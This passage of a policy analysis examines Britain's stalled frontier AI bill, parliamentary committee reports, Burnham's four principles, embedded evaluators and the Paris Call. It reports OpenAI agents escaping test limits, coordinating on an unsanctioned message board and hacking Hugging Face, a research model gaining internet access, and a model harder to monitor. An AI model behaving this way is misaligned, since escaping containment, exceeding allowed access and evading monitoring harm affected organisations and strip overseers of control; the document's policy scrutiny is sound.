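These activities would keep the Institute useful if access stopped again, but they would not replace what Britain lost in September. A certified British firm that can check whether a hospital's AI system works safely still cannot tell ministers what an unreleased American model can do with its safeguards off. The proposals could help preserve access indirectly, however, because American officials have more reason to share models with a body whose tools and research their own testers use.

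## The frontier AI bill that has been promised and not introduced

Labour won the July 2024 general election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". By early December 2026 its ministers had not published even a draft bill, and the business secretary was arguing that Britain should not pass such a law alone.

### What the bill would have required

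The promise became vaguer as soon as Labour took office. In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, the government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). The government gave no date and did not list an AI bill for that session.

No draft is available, so the bill's likely contents can only be inferred from ministers' remarks and newspaper reports. Peter Kyle, technology secretary until September 2025, said Labour would make frontier developers "release their safety data", according to PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI Bill*. In November 2024 he told a Financial Times conference that he would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. He also planned to turn the AI Security Institute into an arm's-length body, which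 ministers fund but do not run day to day. The Guardian later described a short bill that would have required companies to submit their large models to the Institute for testing.

None of these accounts mentioned a power to block a release. Under such a law, a developer could have handed over its model for testing, received an alarming report from the Institute, and still legally released the model on schedule.

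The Tony Blair Institute supported a narrow safety bill, provided ministers openly described it as an early part of a larger programme. Others wanted much broader legislation from the start. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced his own AI (Regulation) Bill in 2023. *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026) describes a statutory AI Authority that would coordinate existing regulators, look for gaps between them and monitor risks across the economy. It also cites research by the Ada Lovelace Institute in which 89% of the public supported an independent regulator. Bills from individual peers rarely become law without government support, and ministers have not adopted his.

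### Why ministers kept putting it off

The first explanation for the delay was American policy. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers, who had hoped to publish the bill by Christmas 2024, had postponed it to the summer. They wanted to align with the new Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Earlier that month Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign the Paris AI summit declaration.

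By June 2025 the reason given for not introducing the bill was copyright. The government had lost a series of votes in the House of Lords over the use of copyrighted work to train AI models, and the Guardian reported that Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" bill covering both safety and copyright. That bill could not be ready before the next King's Speech, which meant a delay of about a year.

Copyright was a poor reason to hold back a testing duty, because whether a model can help someone make a pathogen does not depend on who owns the books in its training data. Ministers could reasonably expect peers to attach copyright amendments to even a narrow AI bill. But joining the two subjects meant that a rule for a handful of developers had to wait until the technology and creative industries settled their dispute, which had no obvious end date.

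Kyle moved to another department in September 2025. When MPs debated AI safety that December, Narayan opened his reply by linking Britain's future prosperity to science, technology and AI, and by pointing to new measures for growth (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The King's Speech of May 2026 did not include a frontier AI bill. Ministers instead carried over the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill from the previous session.

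In a Lords debate on 4 June, one peer said the government was legislating across sectors on cyber security but had "hesitated on a comparable approach to AI safety" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The peer attributed this hesitation to a fear of impeding growth and a belief that regulation had damaged innovation in Europe.

A government witness also told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that "static forms of regulation" might not suit the direction AI was taking, according to UK Parliament's transcript. The witness pointed to the Regulatory Innovation Office and the AI Growth Lab, a scheme for trying out AI products under adjusted rules. Both are meant to make existing regulation work better for new products, and neither obliges frontier developers to do anything.

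The speed of AI progress is a reason to keep the details of testing out of the bill, but only a weak reason not to have one. Narayan told Parliament in September 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate it grows more than fivefold in a year, and a contested bill can easily take that long to pass. A statute that named particular tests would therefore be out of date when it came into force. Parliament often avoids this problem by putting a general duty in the Act and the details in a code that a regulator can revise.

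The Guardian reported on 18 September 2026 that work on a safety law had lapsed late in Keir Starmer's government. Burnham, who succeeded Starmer in July, therefore probably inherited a promise to legislate with little work behind it.

### The position under Andy Burnham

The new Prime Minister gave AI more prominence by promoting Narayan to minister of state on 20 July and having him attend Cabinet. The Joint Committee on Human Rights took this as an encouraging sign, but the government's plans for legislation remained much less clear.

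The BBC reported in September that ministers had rejected an emergency "kill switch" for dangerous models, in a story relayed by Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Within days, however, a government spokesperson warned against assuming that current rules would "always be sufficient" as AI improved, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). When Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, wrote to ask about the government's approach, Narayan (2026) replied that he had not sent Cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation the previous week, though he had published an article on the subject in the Times.

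In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. This description fits the public record better than a settled plan either to legislate or not to.

Narayan's position is that Britain should not legislate for the sake of it. Few people would disagree, but the principle leaves open what evidence would make a law necessary. By the time he joined the Cabinet, developers had weakened their pledges to pause. Within two months, AI agents had broken out of test environments and the Institute had missed a major model. If Narayan considers these events insufficient, he could usefully say what would be enough.

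Burnham has a clearer order of priorities, with international principles first and a British bill, if there is one, afterwards. Koopman (2026) reports in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* that Burnham wants governments, not technology companies, to make the biggest decisions about AI, and that he plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek common rules. His four principles are meant to start that process.

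There is a good argument for this order. If the main economies made the same demands, developers could not escape them by avoiding Britain, and governments would not fear losing business to their neighbours. Britain would also find it easier to persuade other countries if it were not asking them to copy a finished statute.

The G20 works by consensus and includes both the United States and China, so either could hold up an agreement for years or reduce it to generalities. Britain has also tried seeking international agreement before legislating. It obtained international commitments at Seoul in May 2024, and Labour then promised a law to make commitments of that kind binding, but the law did not follow. Burnham has given no date or condition that would stop the same thing happening again.

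### What the business committee recommended

Two parliamentary committees pressed for a law in the autumn. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its inquiry on 13 October with former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, who explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind answered them the same day, followed by the Institute and senior officials. Afterwards Byrne said that "we cannot allow AI companies freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control", according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

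The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* five weeks later, on 18 November. The report identified ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. Seven of the committee's eleven members belong to the governing party, so ministers cannot easily dismiss the report as the work of their opponents.

| Gap | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm, and risk thresholds | Each developer writes its own |
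| Statutory powers for model access | The Institute depends on the developer's consent |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Developers choose their external evaluators and decide what to publish |
| Controls on internal use, training and containment | Developers set their own |
| Safety evidence before release | Developers have no legal duty to produce it |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Developers disclose voluntarily, unless another law happens to apply |
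| Powers to restrict or halt deployment | The developer decides |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | Developers may publish a model's weights, and nobody can recall them |
| Liability and redress | Developers can often pass liability to the businesses that use their models |
| Protection for whistleblowers | General employment law applies, with no scheme for frontier AI |

Some of these gaps would be much easier to close than others. Parliament could give the Institute a right of access, or require developers to report incidents, without first agreeing how much risk from a model is acceptable. But a regulator with the power to stop a model would need a legal definition of unacceptable risk. Without one, it might hesitate to use the power, or lose in court if a developer challenged a ban.

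That definition will be hard to write. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, that people still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Parliament could begin with the few dangers that almost everyone accepts, such as substantial help with biological weapons, and leave the regulator to propose others.

The committee called for a regulator, separate from the Institute, with the power to stop a model. This goes well beyond Labour's original plan because it would take the final decision about a dangerous release away from the developer.

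It also argued that no single kind of measure would be enough and that five may be needed together: targeted legislation for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. These differ mainly in whom they apply to and when. Suppose a criminal uses a new model to shut down a hospital's computers. Targeted legislation could have required tests for that capability before the model went on sale. A duty to prevent harm would hold the developer responsible for taking proper precautions, even if no rule mentioned hospitals. Digital rights could give an injured patient a remedy, criminal law could punish the attacker, and a convention could place similar demands on a developer based abroad.

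The general duty is the most interesting of the five. British health and safety law already imposes one, requiring employers to protect people as far as is reasonably practicable and leaving much of the detail to guidance. Such a duty can cover a danger that nobody foresaw when Parliament passed the Act. But a developer might not learn what counted as reasonable until a regulator or a court had decided the first few cases. Because models change every few months, those decisions would often concern products that were no longer on sale.

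The committee argued that regulation is good for growth because people and businesses will not adopt AI they do not trust. It cited estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to Britain's labour productivity growth, worth up to £38 billion in extra output annually. The argument is plausible, but the estimates cover the benefits of AI in general. They do not measure how much of that growth depends on trust, or how much trust a law on frontier models would create.

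The report mainly covers domestic measures for the short and medium term. The committee is now collecting evidence on a global convention, which it hopes Britain will help secure in 2027. The committee therefore wants Parliament to work on a law while ministers negotiate, whereas Burnham would negotiate first.

### What the human rights committee recommended

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, had reported two months earlier, on 14 September. Its report ended with 59 numbered findings, 20 of them recommendations to government. The committee called for a dedicated AI bill that would also give full effect to the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a human rights treaty that Britain has signed but not ratified.

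According to Rijo, the bill would sort AI systems by risk, with light duties for uses such as shopping and planning social events and heavier ones for dangerous uses. A system with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or deploy it. Companies throughout the supply chain would have to look for such harms and deal with them, in proportion to their role. They would also have to tell people about AI that significantly affects them and explain its purpose. A new regulator could take systems off the market. Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, reports that the committee wanted an oversight body "with teeth".

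Its insistence on covering developers matters for frontier AI because a hospital or a small business cannot examine the inside of a frontier model. A law that regulates only the use of AI therefore puts much of the burden on those who know least about the model. The committee found that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to user organisations, which often have fewer resources and are less able to identify the risks.

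The committee's most far-reaching proposal would prohibit the development and supply of very powerful AI that risks widespread and very serious harm, including systems able to "evade effective human control". Its examples were artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, which may not exist yet.

This ban would be far stricter than anything the business committee proposed, and hard to apply. The Institute can measure how often a model breaks out of a test network, but no accepted test shows that a model could evade control everywhere. A developer could also argue that its model was safe once its safeguards were on. If Parliament adopted the ban, someone would have to decide when a model under development had come too close to being able to evade control, which requires access to models long before release. The committee wants a public consultation on the exact list of prohibited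 practices, and the consultation would need to cover this ban.

The business committee's report would be more useful to a government that wanted to act quickly. The human rights committee's bill would cover employers, police forces, benefit offices and software firms as well as frontier developers, and each would want a say in it. Labour's attempt to combine safety with copyright in one bill has already delayed the safety measures.

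### The argument for a statute

The argument for a law is that it could forbid three things a developer can do now: stop giving the Institute access to its models, keep quiet about a serious incident, and release a model that the government considers dangerous.

Supporters of a law have to establish these facts and also show that the law would make Britain safer, which it would not if it drove developers away or made them less open. Ministers rarely deny the facts and mostly respond to the claim about safety.

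#### Access can be withdrawn

Ministers' first reply is that voluntary access works. On 20 May 2026 Narayan told MPs that the Institute was "one of the only labs in the world" to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, and gave Anthropic's Mythos as an example. This was an achievement few governments could match.

It also described companies' behaviour up to that point, and less than four months later Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the Institute. Ministers could answer that a British statute might not have overcome American pressure, but that answer would not apply to a developer that decides for itself that British testing is too slow or too likely to produce an embarrassing result.

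A legal duty could also improve the access companies already give. It could require a minimum number of days for testing and a version of the model without safeguards, so that the Institute would no longer have to negotiate these before each launch.

#### Incidents can go unreported

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, raised this point with Narayan on 4 September. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), describes how several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test in July, communicated through an unsanctioned message board and hacked Hugging Face. She asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, whether they were adequate, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

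In a statement to Parliament three days later, Narayan said the government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biological security and the other to build a government team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The National Cyber Security Centre had published advice on deploying agents safely. Ministers would consider whether to strengthen protections through the centre's guidance, its framework for assessing organisations' cyber security, or a forthcoming statutory code.

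Most of this would help Britain prevent or survive an incident, but it would not guarantee that the government heard about one. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill comes closest to doing so, but its reporting duties fall mainly on essential services, data centres and certain suppliers to them. If an AI agent attacked a hospital, the hospital might have to report the attack while the agent's developer did not. If the agent escaped inside an American laboratory and damaged nothing in Britain, the Bill would probably not require anyone to report the escape.

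Narayan himself found that the organisations affected in each incident had met the cyber security standards in their jurisdictions. This strengthens the case for a duty on developers, because if an agent can get into an organisation that meets those standards, stronger standards for its potential victims will not be enough.

Companies disclosed the summer's incidents, which is evidence that voluntary reporting can work. But outsiders cannot judge how well it works, because they do not know what companies have left undisclosed. Of the three complaints about the voluntary arrangement, this would be the easiest to fix by law, because a developer can file a confidential report without delaying a product. Companies in other regulated industries do so routinely. The government has not explained why a duty to report incidents would make Britain lose access to models.

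#### Nobody can halt a release

Ministers rejected the kill switch, arguing that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would do little if people could still use it elsewhere or another country developed something similar. Narayan made the point more broadly in his September statement, writing of the risks from AI that "no country can address them alone."

This is right for some dangers. A British order would not stop a criminal abroad from using a model against a British bank. It would do nothing about a model whose weights are already public, or an agent that escapes from a developer's computers in California.

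That argument is much less convincing when the harm begins with British customers. If hospitals, banks and government offices are about to adopt an unreliable agent, keeping it out of Britain protects them even if the rest of the world buys it. Britain does not allow the sale of an unsafe medicine just because people can get it abroad. A stop order would also force the developer to answer the regulator's evidence in public or in court, and other governments might follow Britain's example.

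The business committee's proposal also differs somewhat from a kill switch, which is for an emergency when a model is already in use and perhaps causing damage. The committee wants powers to restrict or halt deployment, which could be used before launch. Stopping a model before launch disrupts fewer customers, and it is the only way to stop an open-weight model. Ministers' objection to a kill switch therefore does not fully address the case for powers to act before launch.

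### Whether a law would cost Britain access to models

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave the government's most direct reply on 6 December, less than three weeks after *Guardrails for growth*. Speaking to the BBC, he warned that Britain could take a legal step and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models" as a result. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he opposed a legal duty to have models independently tested before release and considered it counter-productive. According to *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter, 2026), this was partly because frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China.

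He also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear, according to *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026). That is true, but the business committee had not suggested otherwise. It had proposed four other kinds of measure alongside targeted legislation because it thought none would work alone.

His warning about access deserves a more careful answer, because British companies, scientists and public services increasingly depend on American models. If a developer launched a model late in Britain, or not at all, these users would fall behind competitors abroad. Defenders of British networks could also lack the best tools while attackers elsewhere had them. Ministers are right to treat this as a safety risk as well as an economic one.

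How likely a developer is to leave depends on what the law demands. The leading companies already give the Institute many of their models before release. A duty to continue doing so would add some paperwork and legal risk, which is a weak reason to abandon a large market. They would have a stronger reason to leave if a regulator could delay every launch for an unknown number of weeks, especially if its tests differed from those in other countries. Reynolds's warning is therefore a good argument for a narrow duty with firm deadlines, although he used it to argue against any duty.

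The European Union, California and New York have all placed legal duties on frontier developers, and the leading American companies still do business there. This also counts against him, because it is hard to maintain that no single jurisdiction could pass its own law when two American states have done so. None of those laws is identical to a British testing duty, and the EU is a far larger market, so the comparison does not prove that Britain could do the same without consequences.

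Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is right about the law, but neither he nor Reynolds has produced much evidence about whether a developer would accept those terms. Ministers could ask the companies to state publicly which duties would make them withdraw a product. Specific answers would help Parliament draft a better bill, and the government's argument would be weaker if a company refused to answer.

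Reynolds said that proposing rules with nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the players and no rules. His remark helps his critics, because Britain currently has most of the players and no statute for them. If the two situations are equally bad, that is a reason to look for something between them, and mandatory incident reporting would be a natural place to start.

Support for testing also comes from inside the state. In the same week, Blaise Metreweli, the chief of the intelligence service MI6, called for testing before release to become the norm. This is compatible with Reynolds's position, since a norm can be voluntary. The two disagree only if some developers will not follow the norm without a law, and whether they will is the central question in the dispute.

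### Whether the Institute should become the regulator

If Parliament did create a regulator, the Institute would be the obvious candidate. It has the staff, test networks and knowledge of unreleased models that a new body would take years to acquire. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter rules on advanced AI, wants to turn the Institute into an independent regulator with authority to set and enforce safety standards. PoliticsHome's article also supports giving it a statutory footing and regulatory powers.

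Those are two separate steps. A statutory footing would establish the Institute in law, so a future minister could not close or redirect it without going back to Parliament. The Institute could still remain a research body with no power over anyone. The government's earlier promise of a statutory basis, which ControlAI cites, covered only this first step.

The Tony Blair Institute accepts the first step and rejects the second. It proposes an independent technical body that would develop the science of testing, promote international standards and support outside assessments of developers, but would not regulate them. Its concern about combining testing with regulation is understandable. A developer may show the AI Security Institute an unfinished safeguard to get help finding its weaknesses. If the same body could fine the developer for those weaknesses, the developer's lawyers would want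 to approve everything its engineers shared.

A law can make a company hand over a model much more easily than it can make the company candid. Few legislators would have thought to demand the unreleased prototypes that OpenAI gave the Institute. A company that resented its regulator could supply the required model on the last permitted day and answer each question as briefly as possible, so a statute might give the regulator more reliable access but worse information.

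Supporters of a regulatory role can reply that this kind of trust also has drawbacks, because a body that needs a developer's goodwill may be reluctant to criticise it. In her September letter, Onwurah raised a related concern about ARIA, a public body that funds ambitious research. Its chair, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, planned to stay in the post after taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic. She called this a clear conflict of interest. The case does not involve the Institute, but it shows how close the British state and the developers have become, and why some MPs would prefer more distance.

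The business committee proposes separating testing from enforcement, as Britain already separates investigation from enforcement in aviation. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch has legal powers to obtain evidence, while the Civil Aviation Authority makes and enforces safety rules. Pilots and manufacturers have reason to be frank with the investigators, who look for causes and do not assign blame or punish anyone. Similarly, the Institute could have a legal right to test frontier models, and another body could decide what to do about the results.

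Keeping the Institute separate from a new regulator would not remove the problem completely. Constantin cites a Guardian report that officials fear the Institute could lose its early access to American models if any new regulator were created, even a separate one. A developer would assume, probably correctly, that an alarming finding would reach the regulator. A rule against the Institute sharing it would be absurd, since the regulator would then have to approve or stop a model without the best available evidence about it.

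Parliament could reduce the damage by deciding in advance which information the Institute must pass on. The Institute might have to report a model that crosses a legal threshold for severe risk, but keep confidential the minor weaknesses that a developer fixes before launch. The developer would still have a reason to bring problems to the Institute early, because those it fixed in time would stay private. It would have less reason to cooperate when a problem was severe and it had no fix, but voluntary cooperation is already least dependable then.

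## The best-practice paper and four principles of autumn 2026

While ministers were deciding whether to introduce a bill, the government set out what it wanted from developers in two non-binding documents. The AI Security Institute published a technical paper on 12 October 2026, and Burnham announced four principles on 30 November. Both follow from his speech to the United Nations on 22 September, in which he committed Britain to work towards principles and standards for the secure and suitably open development of the most capable AI. The paper is a first step towards the standards. Burnham wants the principles to become an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

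### Risks that begin before release

The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argued that AI had improved faster than several of the practices for managing its risks and overseeing it. The Institute was especially concerned that risks now emerge during development, before release. It called for new technical practices and controls, and offered to work on them with developers and other governments.

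Two incidents support the Institute's concern. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test, and in September an OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet. Neither involved a customer. The Institute usually tests a model shortly before launch, which would have been too late to prevent either incident.

Two documents from the previous fortnight show more concretely what controls on development can involve. One, the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), reports that the Institute had made the changes it promised after its own July incident, such as limiting agents' internet access and monitoring evaluations as they run. A developer could use much the same controls during training, when a model also attempts long tasks with little supervision.

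The other is OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September. OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, daily operations and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves. OpenAI admitted that safety cases for AI could not yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

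OpenAI, a leading developer, did not specify who should require the documents, but it used the language of obligation two weeks before the Institute avoided such language.

The Institute's paper goes further than the Seoul commitments on development. The companies that signed the commitments promised to assess risks before and during training only "as appropriate", and each wrote its own framework, whereas the Institute wants practices that the whole industry can share. Unlike the commitments, however, the paper has no signatories.

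### How best practice could become a standard

The Institute wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers", which it had no power to do anyway. The statement was probably meant to reassure the companies whose engineers would have to help. If they expected every good idea to become a legal duty, they would have a reason to argue for the least demanding version of each.

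The paper does say that best practice "could later inform formal technical standards". If several developers found a reliable way to cut off a training run when the model contacts an outside computer, the Institute could measure how often the method works, and its counterparts abroad could repeat the test. A standards body could then turn the method into a requirement that an auditor can check, such as a time limit in seconds for the cut-off. The standard would still be voluntary, but banks could write it into their contracts with developers, and Parliament could refer to it in an Act.

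Some of the international institutions needed to oversee frontier AI exist. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a network of public bodies from nine countries and the European Union, which completed its first guidance document in July. Its members include the United States but not China. The guidance covers how to evaluate models, which should be easier to agree on than what a developer must do when the results are bad.

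This route is slow. In March 2025 the Institute's director said people should not expect mature standards for the AI already in use while developers were looking ahead to far more disruptive technology (Hersey, 2025, *Don’t expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*). This is still a problem, because a formal standard often takes years to write and the leading developers now replace their models every few months.

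Narayan announced the paper in his speech on 12 October, which he opened with the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, he said, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so it appointed four inspectors. He used the story to argue that expert institutions matter as well as laws. He was right, but the inspectors also had a statutory power to enter the mills, and the Institute has no comparable power to enter a laboratory.

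### The Institute's letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November the Institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter. He read two passages to the Liaison Committee the next day and published the letter that afternoon. The directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development". They did not know how far this would go, or whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, known as recursive self-improvement. They believed that AI could, on the current course, advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

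The letter supported the principles but was probably not their only source. It arrived a day before Burnham spoke, and he told the committee that he had taken "considerable advice" first. The Prime Minister's Office said he had also spoken on the Saturday to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and to Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

The directors were more cautious than the Prime Minister. In the passages he read out, they twice called themselves or the outlook "highly uncertain", while his office's announcement quotes him as saying that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". Burnham also told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. The increase is a good reason to worry about criminals using AI, but not evidence that developers are losing control of it.

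### The four principles

Burnham's first principle, human control, is that AI should do what people want and that people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Under the Seoul commitments, a company may continue with a risky model if it judges the remaining risk to be below its own threshold. The new principle has no threshold, which makes it stricter but harder to apply. Anthropic had reported in September that Mythos 5.1 might be harder to monitor than earlier models, and the principle gives no way to decide whether such a model is still under control.

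Under the second principle, transparency, developers should tell governments and the public what they know about the risks and report incidents quickly. Incident reporting is the clearest advance on Seoul, where companies made no specific promise to do it. But Burnham did not define an incident or set a deadline like the 24-hour one in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

The third principle is that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks. The Seoul text left such checks to each company's discretion. In the transcript posted by Byrne, Burnham suggested that the experts might be "potentially embedded within the AI labs", but the written version from his office does not mention embedding. Neither version explains who would choose the experts or what would happen if a company disagreed with them.

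The fourth principle, AI for good, is the vaguest. Seoul signatories had already promised to build AI that helps with the world's greatest challenges. Burnham added that developers should concentrate their models in the hands of good actors and keep them from bad ones. He did not say that this rules out publishing the weights of a dangerous model, but taken literally it would, since a developer cannot choose who downloads them.

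### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Independent verification is the easiest principle to test, because two of the leading developers have already given outsiders access. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff got company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions. It gives its other evaluators less access and narrower publication rights.

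METR published its first results from this work on 5 November. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

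METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but was very unsure of this too. Until then, outsiders had relied mainly on Anthropic's own account of how much AI was speeding up its research.

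METR also checked that account. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

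METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is a much better check than the Seoul commitments provide, because an outsider with access to private evidence publicly questioned a company's judgement about its own threshold. However, METR could not make Anthropic change that judgement.

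OpenAI followed in mid-November 2026 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter as much as a redaction, since a warning published after a launch cannot affect the decision to launch.

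Before the arrangement began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges pointed out that an accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

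The November reports weaken the charge that METR is too close to Anthropic, since METR criticised the company on a sensitive subject. They don't resolve the point about authority, because Anthropic can send METR away, while a bank has no such power over its supervisors. In EconoTimes' report, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face raised a different concern, that access is not enough unless evaluators have the right expertise and others can repeat their tests. Others could not repeat much of METR's work at Anthropic without the same access.

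### Byrne's complaint about redactions

After Burnham set out his principles, Byrne told him that Anthropic had "redacted a lot of the evidence" in an evaluator's report. Byrne was right about the redactions, but he described the report as being about how Anthropic uses AI to keep AI safe, when its main subject was how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

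Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In its October announcement, Anthropic had given broader reasons for keeping some information private, saying that the information could help malicious actors and that details of computing power and training are commercially sensitive.

Anthropic's explanation is reasonable. If a report explained how the company had doubled its pace, competitors could copy the method, and the report would speed up what it warned about. But the redactions also serve Anthropic's commercial interests, and readers cannot tell how many were necessary.

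Bank supervisors also keep most of what they learn about individual banks secret, but the public can accept this more easily because a regulator can act on the information. METR has no such power, and its influence comes mainly from what it publishes, so a redaction weakens METR more than secrecy weakens a bank supervisor.

Governments could reduce this problem without publishing anything. Developers could let the AI Security Institute read METR's full report in confidence, just as a regulator can inspect an auditor's private working papers. When Byrne asked whether the companies would really accept Burnham's principles, the Prime Minister had a good opening to ask for this access. Burnham replied that the principles had come partly from conversations with the companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed. He did not say in that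 exchange whether he found the redactions acceptable.

### The Paris Call

Three weeks before Burnham's announcement, President Macron of France had brought governments and AI companies together for a similar purpose. About 50 people took part in Paris or online, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. Macron's priorities were independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers.

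The result was the Paris Call of 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries that signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The nine companies that signed were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Early press reports gave somewhat different totals.

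Only five of the 20 companies that have signed the Seoul commitments are on this list. Google, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI are missing, as are all the Chinese developers. Neither the American nor the Chinese government signed.

| | Seoul commitments, 2024 | Burnham's principles, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a model | No development or release if the company judges the remaining risk too high | People can step in when AI goes wrong | Developers commit to shutdown mechanisms, including during training and internal use |
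| Incidents | No specific promise to report them | Developers report them quickly | Signatories recognise the value of better reporting arrangements |
| Outside evaluation | Companies consider the results "as appropriate" | Independent experts can check developers' work | Developers support it "where appropriate" |
| Deadline | Frameworks due before the February 2025 summit | None | None |
| Companies that agreed | 20 | None | 9 |

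The promise on shutdown mechanisms is the most useful addition, because a company either has such a mechanism or lacks one. The promise also covers training and internal use, where the Seoul text was weakest. The section on incidents is much less firm. Signatories agreed that rapid alerts are essential, but committed only to "exploring whether" a mechanism for cooperation would help.

Signatories make one unexpectedly strong commitment, to "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. Britain signed this although it had no authority overseeing frontier AI. It also signed a statement that there was consensus on the need for a clear and predictable regulatory framework. Ministers could say that voluntary standards would satisfy both, but a reader who knew only the Paris text would expect Britain to be preparing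 a law.

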